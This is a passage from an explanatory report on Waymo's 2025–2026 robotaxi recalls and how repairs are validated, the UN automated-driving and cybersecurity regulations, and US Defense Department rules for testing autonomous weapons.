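Incidents with school buses continued after the repair. The NTSB is investigating two in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months later. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had worked. It said that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, but did not publish the total. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives 19 violations recorded by the Austin school district and six by schools in Atlanta. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

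Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). Something probably improved, because the company had received 12 citations in about seven weeks between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. But a citation is issued only if somebody records the violation and acts on it, so the lack of citations does not prove that the cars have stopped passing buses. It also does not explain what went wrong between November and March.

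### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

The next failures were on freeways. Waymo's filing for the June 2026 recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Some failed to recognise the construction zone, and others gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

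Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of construction zones, changed their priority relative to other hazards and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Remote assistants also gained more ways to help a car that had entered one. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all the cars had the update by 29 June. In its reply quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Waymo stressed that it had restricted its freeway service voluntarily and had notified regulators itself.

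*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the new recall documents, reports that the same hazard then returned, with eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a car used the shoulder to try to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Accounts differ on the dates. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) says three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, while Rivers says three cars entered a construction zone the day before the incident with the police.

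California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active work zones. Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume the service. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets. The ban will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

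Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The cars stay off freeways until there is one. Rivers puts the recall at 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which matches the figure for the June recall and may have been carried over by mistake.

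### A police officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

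The collision seems to involve a problem similar to those in Tempe and San Francisco, where the software lost information about a person it had already detected. The software has to keep track of an officer who is out of sight for a few seconds, but it must not retain the officer's instruction for too long, since the officer may have changed it.

Attackers could exploit hand signals as well as the written signs described earlier, since anyone in a reflective vest could wave a taxi into danger. The car therefore needs to keep checking for traffic and pedestrians while it follows an instruction.

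### How a low crash rate and a repeated failure can both be true

The injury figures in the table above amount to about 0.7 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers. The school-bus fault produced 12 citations over roughly 14 million miles, or fewer than one per million. If one in every 1,000 of those illegal passes injured a child, the fault would add less than 0.001 injury crashes per million miles and raise Waymo's rate by about 0.1 per cent, which is too small a change to detect in the crash statistics.

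A car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be unreliable in one rare situation, because a crash rate averages over all driving, most of which doesn't involve school buses. The risk to a child getting off a bus depends on how often the car fails when it meets a stopped school bus. If a taxi meets one every 20,000 miles (an invented figure), 12 failures in 14 million miles would be one failure in about 60 encounters.

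Waymo's cars share the same weaknesses, whereas human drivers' weaknesses differ from person to person. For example, the 13 freeway events in the June recall fell on only three days, with five cars making the mistake on one day and seven on another. A construction site that the cars misinterpret can affect every taxi that reaches it until someone at the company notices.

Most of these failures are also missing from the crash data simply because driving past a school bus or into a closed lane counts as a crash only if the car hits something. The human benchmark did not cover freeways either. A regulator who waited for the crash rate to rise would act only after somebody got hurt, so the California ban makes sense even though Waymo's freeway incidents had injured nobody.

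The crash rate still matters when deciding how to respond to a recall. If a city banned the taxis, people would drive themselves on many of the same trips and, by Waymo's figures, there would be more injuries. Restricting the taxis only where they fail keeps most of the benefit. California, for example, banned them from freeways but let them keep using other roads.

### Which claims the recalls defeat

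Waymo has publicly described its method but not every claim in its safety case, so the claims below are reconstructions of what such a case would need to contain. The table includes a recall from May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* for that recall describes an empty taxi that reached an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit.

| Recall | Claim it defeats | What a repair has to show |
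|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | The car stays stopped until the bus's lights are off and its arm is in | The car waits even when it believes it is in the bus's way, and for any other reason it might drive on |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | The car keeps out of water it cannot cross | It recognises deep water at night, in rain and at full speed |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | The car recognises a construction zone and keeps out | It avoids closures of many layouts, including ones missing from its map |
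| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | The June repair worked | The same as in June, with an explanation of why the earlier tests were not enough |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | The car obeys a person directing traffic | It behaves safely when the person is hidden for a moment or changes the signal |

Each recall disproves a narrow claim about how the cars behave. Whether it also disproves the main claim, absence of unreasonable risk, depends on how much risk the failure adds and who bears it. Waymo points to its overall record, and in November it again said that its cars greatly reduce injury crashes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged the freeway risk unacceptable.

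The incidents after the repair damage the safety case more than the original faults do. Waymo's argument relies on finding problems in service and correcting them, because no developer can anticipate everything. The company found and repaired the school-bus fault within two months of the first event, which supports that part of the argument. But if cars keep passing buses after a completed repair, there is reason to doubt how Waymo validates this and other repairs.

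### Checking that a repair worked

The November 2025 repair dealt with one cause by stopping the car from giving priority to moving out of a bus's way. A car might also pass a bus because it fails to detect the stop arm, mistakes a school bus for an ordinary one, or classifies the bus as parked. NHTSA is using its query to find the causes of the later incidents. Until it does, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the first repair failed or whether a second fault produced the same behavior.

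Engineers can start by replaying the recorded incidents in simulation with the new software. If the car still passes the bus, the repair has failed. If it stops, the software handles those scenes but may have been adjusted to fit them, so engineers also need new scenes that differ in ways that might matter, such as the position of the bus, the traffic behind the taxi and how long the taxi has been waiting. Because the August fault came from a change to a different part of the software, these scenes have to stay in the test set for every later release.

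Evidence from the road must then show how often the car still fails. With the invented figures above, the unrepaired car passes one stopped bus in 60. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of 180 encounters without a failure would be (59/60)^180, or about 5 per cent, so such a run is reasonable evidence that the repair had some effect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car now fails fewer than one time in 1,000, Waymo would need 3,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet about 200 stopped buses a week and could collect 3,000 encounters in 15 school weeks.

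Waymo can therefore check a repair for one situation much faster than it can measure a death rate, if it counts the encounters correctly. A car that does not recognise a stopped school bus will not log the encounter, so a count based only on the cars' own logs would leave out some of the worst failures. Waymo needs an independent record, such as video from the buses or reports from schools. The school districts in Austin and Atlanta have already supplied part of one.

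Tests on freeway closures need to be counted by site, because one site can mislead many cars in the same way. Ten taxis passing the same row of cones correctly is much closer to one successful test than to ten. To show that its cars misread fewer than one closure in 100, Waymo would need about 300 different closures without a mistake. It could build some on a test track, have human drivers supervise the cars at others, and run the software on recordings from the rest.

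Keeping the cars off freeways is also a repair, because it narrows the operating domain so that the safety case no longer needs the false claim. It works immediately, and Waymo only has to show that its routing software never sends a car onto a freeway. But trips that used freeways move to ordinary streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions, so Waymo should check how this affects its crash rate. To return to freeways, the company must again show that its cars recognise a closed lane. It began resuming freeway driving in June, nine days after it started to install the new software.

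## The UN regulations on automated driving and vehicle cybersecurity

Waymo set its own acceptance criteria and judged whether it had met them, because no US federal rule required it to submit a safety case for approval. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted two texts that provide for an outside check on such judgements. They apply to automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving within a defined operating domain. The texts cover systems in both driverless taxis and private cars that may ask a person to take over. An older UN regulation covers vehicle cybersecurity.

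### Two texts with different legal effects

*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that the two texts share their technical requirements but belong to different treaties.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | United States, China, Canada, EU, Japan, United Kingdom |
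| Legal effect | Binds the countries that apply it, which accept each other's approvals | Each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | A national approval authority | An assessor, depending on national law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Members can object until the end of January 2027 | Established on 24 June 2026 |

The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object to the Regulation, which fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* therefore gave too early a date for the Regulation when it reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month.

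Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and Russia, voted for the Global Technical Regulation and three abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these negotiations. A vote in favour does not change a country's law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give written reasons if it finds that it cannot. China is writing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

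### What a manufacturer has to provide

The manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road. This includes periodic internal and external audits, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley. Uber had no such system in 2018. Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the approval authority or its appointed testing organisation checks, for example, that the company's safety policy sets out who is responsible for safety and how the company involves its staff.

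The manufacturer has to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulation tools are credible. The assessor can then run confirmatory tests. According to drafting proposals listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the assessor may draw on the claims in the safety case when choosing scenarios, and may test the vehicle inside its operating domain, at the boundary or outside it. If the vehicle has a collision during testing, the manufacturer has to find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

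The results go into a safety case, which must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" because it connects the hazards a company found to the tests it ran.

After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report serious events to the authorities. The vehicle must also record safety-related data. Because serious crashes are rare, the European Commission has studied warning signs that appear more often. The study used recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88 per cent of the time. This measure would be less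 useful for failures like Waymo's at school buses, where there may be no vehicle ahead.

The texts also contain general rules about driving. One clause in the draft Global Technical Regulation would require a vehicle that has been in a collision to stay where it is unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directs it to move. Cruise's taxi would have broken this rule in San Francisco. The rule is simpler than Cruise's own logic, which required the software to work out which part of the car had hit the woman. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main trade association for carmakers in the United States, objected that the clause seems to assume that help is always close by. A taxi that waits half an hour in a fast lane is also dangerous.

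### The required level of safety

The Regulation requires an automated driving system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, quotes this requirement from the draft that went to the vote. The wording in the draft Global Technical Regulation was almost the same.

Neither text gives a crash rate or a reaction time for this driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal from July 2026 under which manufacturers explain how they have applied the concept. They can compare the vehicle with a model of a driver, a list of good driving behaviours, or both, and the guidance does not rank these methods. The approval authority then judges whether the explanation is good enough.

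This leaves a lot of room for different answers. In the earlier example of a child who suddenly appears ahead of a car, a driver who took half a second longer to react hit the child instead of stopping in time. A manufacturer whose software also hits the child could pass if it defines the careful driver as the slower one, and fail if it chooses the faster one. The Dutch approval authority is considering a stricter and more concrete definition for lane-keeping systems, under which a careful driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

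### Why the drafters relied on arguments and audits

An earlier rule, UN Regulation 157, was more specific. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and at first it applied only at speeds up to 60 km/h. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes how the regulation uses two models of a driver to decide which motorway collisions are preventable. The system has to avoid every collision that the model driver would avoid.

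One of these models represents a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, this driver needs about 42 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle comes into view 45 metres ahead, the collision counts as preventable, and a car that hits the obstacle fails.

A fixed list of tests works for a few kinds of event on a motorway. The 2026 texts have to cover motorways, city streets and automated parking, with any combination of sensors and software. Even a long list would leave out most situations, and developers could adjust their software to pass the listed tests. In March 2026, Japan's representative, speaking for the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail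 criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

A numerical limit on deaths is hard to verify before a vehicle is approved. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative figure of one death in 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles meet that figure. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night would take about 34 years to accumulate those hours. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target for Britain partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. It also said that crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road.

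These reasons justify requiring more than tests, but they do not show that an audit can replace a test where a good one exists. A regulator could, for example, require a safety case and also require every driverless taxi to stop for a school bus on a test track. The confirmatory tests could include this scenario, but the assessor decides whether to run them and which scenarios to use.

### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

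UN Regulation 155 took the same approach to cybersecurity five years earlier. It has been in force since January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. It requires an authority to certify the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, for up to three years. The authority must then approve each type of vehicle, after checking that the manufacturer has assessed the risks, put protections in place and tested them. The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, also tests a sample of these protections on a vehicle. An annex lists known threats, including false messages on a vehicle's internal network, which the researchers used to control the Jeep.

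The Regulation prescribes no method for assessing risk, and most manufacturers follow ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard. Engineers list what an attacker might want to interfere with, such as the steering commands, and what harm could result. They rate the harm from negligible to severe, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. They then trace the paths an attacker could take and rate how feasible each one is. They combine the harm and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to remove, reduce, share (through insurance, for example) or accept the risk.

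One method in the standard rates an attack's feasibility by adding up points for the effort it needs. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. The table applies the standard's example scales to an attack like the one on the Jeep, and the level chosen in each row is an estimate.

| What the attacker needs | Discovering the attack | Repeating it after publication |
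|---|---|---|
| Time | More than six months: 19 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Skill | Experts in several fields: 8 | One proficient person: 3 |
| Knowledge of the vehicle | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited, over the phone network: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 27, very low | 4, high |
| Risk value if the harm is severe | 2 | 5 |

The vehicle is the same in both columns. A manufacturer that scored the attack before anyone had found it might have accepted a risk of 2, but a single publication could then raise that risk to 5 for every car with that radio. A low feasibility score therefore means that an attack is hard to discover, which gives little protection if the attack is easy to copy.

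For this reason, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to keep its risk assessment up to date, watch for and respond to attacks on vehicles already on the road, and report the results to the authority at least once a year. The Regulation is vaguer about testing. It requires tests to be "appropriate and sufficient" but does not specify how long a red team should work or what access it should have. The trials on the Little Bird showed that a failed attack means little unless the reader knows both.

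### Where the safety and cybersecurity files must agree

A driverless taxi in Europe will need approval under both regulations, and different people may prepare and review the file for each. Both files describe the same vehicle, so if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

Suppose a taxi stops after a collision and waits for a remote assistant to check that nobody is underneath and then send a command to move. The two teams might write the following.

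| Question | Safety file | Cybersecurity file |
|---|---|---|
| What harm could a false command to move do? | The car could drag a person | The car could end up in the wrong place |
| What happens if the car suspects an attack? | An assistant connects within five seconds | The car cuts its outside connections |
| How quickly does the car react? | It starts to brake half a second after a person appears | Checking that each message is genuine adds a tenth of a second |
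| Which software does the evidence cover? | The current version | The version that the red team attacked last year |

The first row affects the risk rating. For an attack of medium feasibility, the example table in ISO/SAE 21434 gives a risk of 4 if the harm is severe but only 2 if it is moderate. If nobody has told the security team about the person under the car, it could accept a risk that the safety team would have rejected.

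In the second row, each team's choice is sensible on its own, but together the choices leave the taxi stranded in the road with nobody able to check underneath it. An attacker might trigger the alarm on purpose. In the third row, the extra tenth of a second adds 1.1 metres to the stopping distance at 25 miles per hour. If the safety case has a margin of 2 metres, the delay uses up more than half of it.

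The British engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) recommends listing the subsystems that must be fault-free before a vehicle may operate in a given mode. The safety and cybersecurity teams can both use this list if a hijacked subsystem counts as faulty. The safety team also has to consider that a hijacked subsystem, unlike many broken ones, can keep working and send false data. The teams would also need a shared list of hazards, with one rating for each, and a rule that when one team changes its file, the other reviews the matching part of its own.

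### Objections and replies

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of the Global Technical Regulation but raised many objections to the draft. It argued that "no jurisdiction currently possesses the technical capacity" to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for. It also complained that the draft did not specify what qualifications auditors and independent reviewers need.

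UN Regulation 185 includes requirements for the competence of approval authorities. When Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether these apply to an authority that only accepts another country's approval, the British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. This makes sense because the accepting country does not repeat the assessment, but it means the safety of a taxi in Zurich could depend on the skills of officials in another country. Assessors will learn with practice, and October 2026 saw the start of a series of workshops where countries can compare how they apply the rules.

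The task may also be getting harder because some developers now use a single AI model for the whole job of driving, from camera images to decisions. Japan has warned that assessors know little about how such a model reaches a decision, and that investigators will struggle to find the cause of an accident. A manufacturer that uses one could have difficulty providing the root-cause analysis expected after a collision in testing.

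Manufacturers worry about confidentiality because a safety case reveals years of engineering work. The Alliance wants authorities to request as little information as possible and reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements. It also fears that American courts would let plaintiffs see a company's internal safety analyses and use them as admissions. UN Regulation 155 partly addresses the confidentiality concern by letting a manufacturer keep its most sensitive documents and show them to the authority for inspection. This protects trade secrets from competitors, but it also keeps the evidence from independent researchers. The fear of lawsuits is harder to address. An engineer who expects a lawyer to read the safety case has a reason to leave out doubts, but the document is only useful if it records them.

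The Alliance's other main complaint was that the "competent and careful" driver standard cannot be measured. It preferred "absence of unreasonable risk", which the texts also use. That standard is no easier to measure, but it is more familiar to the industry and does not compare the vehicle with a human driver.

Such vague standards lead to uneven national judgements. Under UN Regulation 185, a manufacturer could take its vehicle to whichever authority it expects to be most lenient, and other countries that apply the Regulation would then have to accept the approval. The drafters have responded with a guidance document. Its November 2026 version is meant to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspectors apply the texts (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The guidance adds no new obligations, so it can reduce disagreements but not settle them. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed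 more uniform audits and clearer, measurable classes of reportable events (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It also proposed an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. For that month's meeting, Britain also submitted a list of places where the Regulation contains a requirement but no way of assessing it, or an assessment with no matching requirement.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national decision to the UN approval. A vehicle first needs type approval, for which the Department for Transport expects to use UN Regulation 185, including its safety case. The transport secretary then decides whether the vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally" on British roads. The Act aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with them than without them.

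The government proposed ten principles for this decision in June 2026. They concern behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and responding to the emergency services, because the public and other respondents mostly described good driving in those terms. Any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so Waymo could not rely on its Phoenix crash rate alone. The principles leave out cybersecurity, which the government plans to cover elsewhere in its rules, so British officials will also need to check that the two sets of evidence agree.

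American law instead has manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards have to be objective enough for them to do so. The Alliance argues that NHTSA has no legal power to review a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale. Sidley thinks that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but that the text may still influence American rules and companies.

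The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would require developers to have a safety case. Sidley writes that it would also expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. The bill was still before Congress in March 2026. If a final version removed the states' powers, California might no longer be able to ban a company from its freeways, as it did with Waymo. NHTSA would then need the staff and authority to act as quickly as California could.

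NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance. It asked for comments in July 2026 and will accept them for a year. Possible chapters include safety cases, work zones, remote assistance and what a vehicle should do after a crash. Companies will be free to ignore the guidance, so NHTSA will still have to rely mainly on investigations and recalls after something has gone wrong.

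## How the US military tests autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense decides for itself whether its autonomous weapons are safe enough to use, whereas a carmaker that wants approval under the UN rules has to satisfy an outside authority. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), writes the rules, pays for the weapons and runs many of the tests. The main check on its judgement is that some testers and approving officials do not belong to the programme building the weapon.

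The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon and what testing it needs. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for operational tests, in which typical users try a system in realistic conditions before it enters service. It also covers live-fire tests, which check whether the system survives attack and destroys its targets. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) mainly covers the earlier tests engineers use to find faults during design.

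| Document | Status | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Binding on the whole department | The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need |
| Manual 5000.101, December 2024 | Binding, though it makes some tests optional | The director of operational testing can approve exceptions for programmes on an oversight list |
| Guidebook, September 2025 | Advice | None needed |

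A weapons company has to follow these documents only as far as its contract requires. The manual therefore tells testers to help draft contracts, so the department gets access to the training data, the trained model and the developer's safety documents.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that month how the department would limit the risks if the updated directive shortened testing or sped up fielding.

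The update had not yet come out on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for changes to the directive's definitions. The 90 days ended on 3 September. Anyone applying the 2023 directive or the manual, which takes part of its authority from the directive, should therefore check for a newer version. Congress may also add rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Today) reports that a Senate panel approved some for autonomous weapons in the summer.

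### Which weapons need senior approval

The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Suppose the navy wants an armed, uncrewed boat to stop an enemy from laying mines in a strait. If an operator picks out one minelayer on a screen and the boat then steers itself to that vessel, the boat is semi-autonomous. It is also semi-autonomous if the operator picks a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla. But if the order is to attack any minelayer of a certain model that enters the strait, the boat is autonomous, because a type of vessel does not count as a specific group under the directive.

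The autonomous version needs approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the decision on development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the decision on fielding. They have to verify these points, among others:

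| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that they can do so with the actual controls and training |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
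| Security | The design limits the chance and consequences of failure, including through cybersecurity | The protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Correction | – | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials also check that the boat will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator.

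The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until there is a threshold for minelaying craft in a crowded strait, the three officials have to decide how many mistaken attacks on fishing boats are acceptable. A European authority has to make a similar judgment about how good a careful driver is.

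The directive defines failure more broadly than many safety rules do. Its definition includes jamming, decoys, false signals and enemy cyberattacks as well as software errors and human mistakes. A programme manager therefore cannot leave attacks out of the safety analysis on the grounds that the security team handles them.

### Exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons do not need the senior approvals. The largest exemption is for weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. These weapons are presumably exempt because such attacks leave no time for a person to choose each target, and because the weapons only react to something coming towards them.

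A Patriot battery in automatic mode, defending an air base against missiles, would probably qualify for the exemption, even though this kind of weapon shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption waives only the senior review, so the testing requirements still apply.

"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, so the department can take a prototype to an exercise or experiment without the second approval. It needs the first approval only when formal development begins. Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work. Breaking Defense pointed out that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still at that experimental stage. This exemption lets engineers try ideas before they commit to a design, but it also leaves people near an early trial dependent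 on ordinary range safety rules.

In urgent cases, any of the senior officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews. The waiver clause applies to the approvals but not to the directive's separate section on testing, so on a plain reading, a weapon with a waiver must still be tested. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that requires notification of such waivers. Without notification, outsiders might not learn about a waiver.

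### What has to happen after a change

A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Engineers have to test smaller changes to check that they have not weakened critical safety features and to look for any new "operating state", meaning a new condition the weapon can be in.

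The minelaying example shows why a small addition can mean a lot of work. If the boat has four states (patrolling, tracking, attacking and returning), there are 12 possible moves from one state to another. An update that adds a fifth state, in which the boat relays radio messages for other boats, raises the number to 20. Testers have to consider the eight new moves, including whether the boat could go straight from relaying a message to attacking without first tracking a target. The directive says that changes of this kind may require repeating operational tests of the whole system.

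The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that uses AI. An enemy may change its decoys within weeks, and a weapon that takes a year to update would be of little use against them. But every update makes earlier test results less relevant. A programme can update a weapon quickly and keep its test results relevant only if it can repeat most of its tests quickly, which is why the directive calls for automated tests and simulation whenever feasible.

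### Test data that the developer never sees

The manual separates the data for a machine-learning model into four sets. Developers train the model on the first set and adjust its settings with the second. They share the third with the testers to measure how well the finished model works. The testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from the developers. It has to represent real operations and include conditions missing from the training data.

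The testers need a secret set of images because a developer can overestimate a network's accuracy by choosing the version that scores best on a known set. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the boat's recognition network, each of which correctly classifies 90 per cent of vessels, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will typically score nearly 92 per cent by chance. The developer picks that version and reports its score in good faith, although it is no better than the others. On 1,000 new images, it will most likely score about 90 per cent. The overestimate is larger if the developer also looks at the failures and adjusts the network to fix them.

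A secret set helps only if it contains the right images. If the testers also overlook the round floats that fishermen stack on deck, which might look like mines, neither set will reveal the problem. According to the manual, the independent set should grow over time, and testers must define what would make their tests adequate. Its examples include measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test data contain the combinations of features found in real operations. The testers decide what scores to require.

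The manual requires testing the network inside the complete weapon, but testing it by itself is optional. This makes sense because engineers may have to compress a network to fit the boat's computer, and the compressed version can behave differently. Testers also have to check whether users can predict what the system will do, even outside its expected limits, and notice unexpected behaviour in time to stop it. Patriot crews could pass their standard drills without showing either ability.

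Live-fire tests have to include attacks on the AI. The manual lists poisoning, in which an attacker alters the model's data, and evasion, in which an attacker uses deceptive inputs to make the model give a wrong result. Testers must also try to extract information from the model by querying it. Once the weapon is in service, testers help monitor it, for example through automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version of the software.

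The manual explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI, because procedures for testing them were not mature. The agents that won simulated dogfights learned largely through reinforcement learning. A weapon built around such an agent would still need the tests that the directive requires, but its testers would have no binding manual to follow. The department planned to extend the manual as methods improved.

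### How the guidebook's methods fit together

The guidebook describes itself as "not a directive". It covers 13 challenges in testing autonomous systems and matches them with methods, including many from earlier sections, such as STPA, formal verification, isolating critical code and runtime assurance. According to the guidebook, when a machine acts without a person in control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the people who design, build and test the machine.

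Requirements come first because they determine what the tests measure. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test. For example, nobody can test "The boat must not attack civilians" as it stands. Engineers might replace it with "By day or night, in waves of up to 1.5 metres, the boat attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the fishing vessels it meets." By the rule of three, testers would need 3,000 representative encounters without an attack to support this with 95 per cent confidence. They could run most of them in simulation and repeat a sample at sea.

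Three thousand encounters might still miss an unusual combination of conditions, so the testers also have to consider which combinations their tests cover. Suppose they describe each encounter by 12 factors with ten values each, as in the street-scene example in the first section. Trying all 10^12 combinations is impossible. Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques named in the manual, instead ensures that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. There are 6,600 such pairs and each encounter covers 66 of them, so at least 100 encounters are necessary. A known mathematical arrangement covers all the pairs in 121. Covering every combination of values for any three factors takes no more than 1,331 encounters.

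This finds faults that depend on two or three conditions, such as glare and a low hull, very efficiently. It would probably miss a fault that requires four particular conditions. Running each combination once also gives little information about how often the boat fails under those conditions. The 3,000 encounters are still needed because they have to match what the boat will really meet, while the 1,331 are spread evenly.

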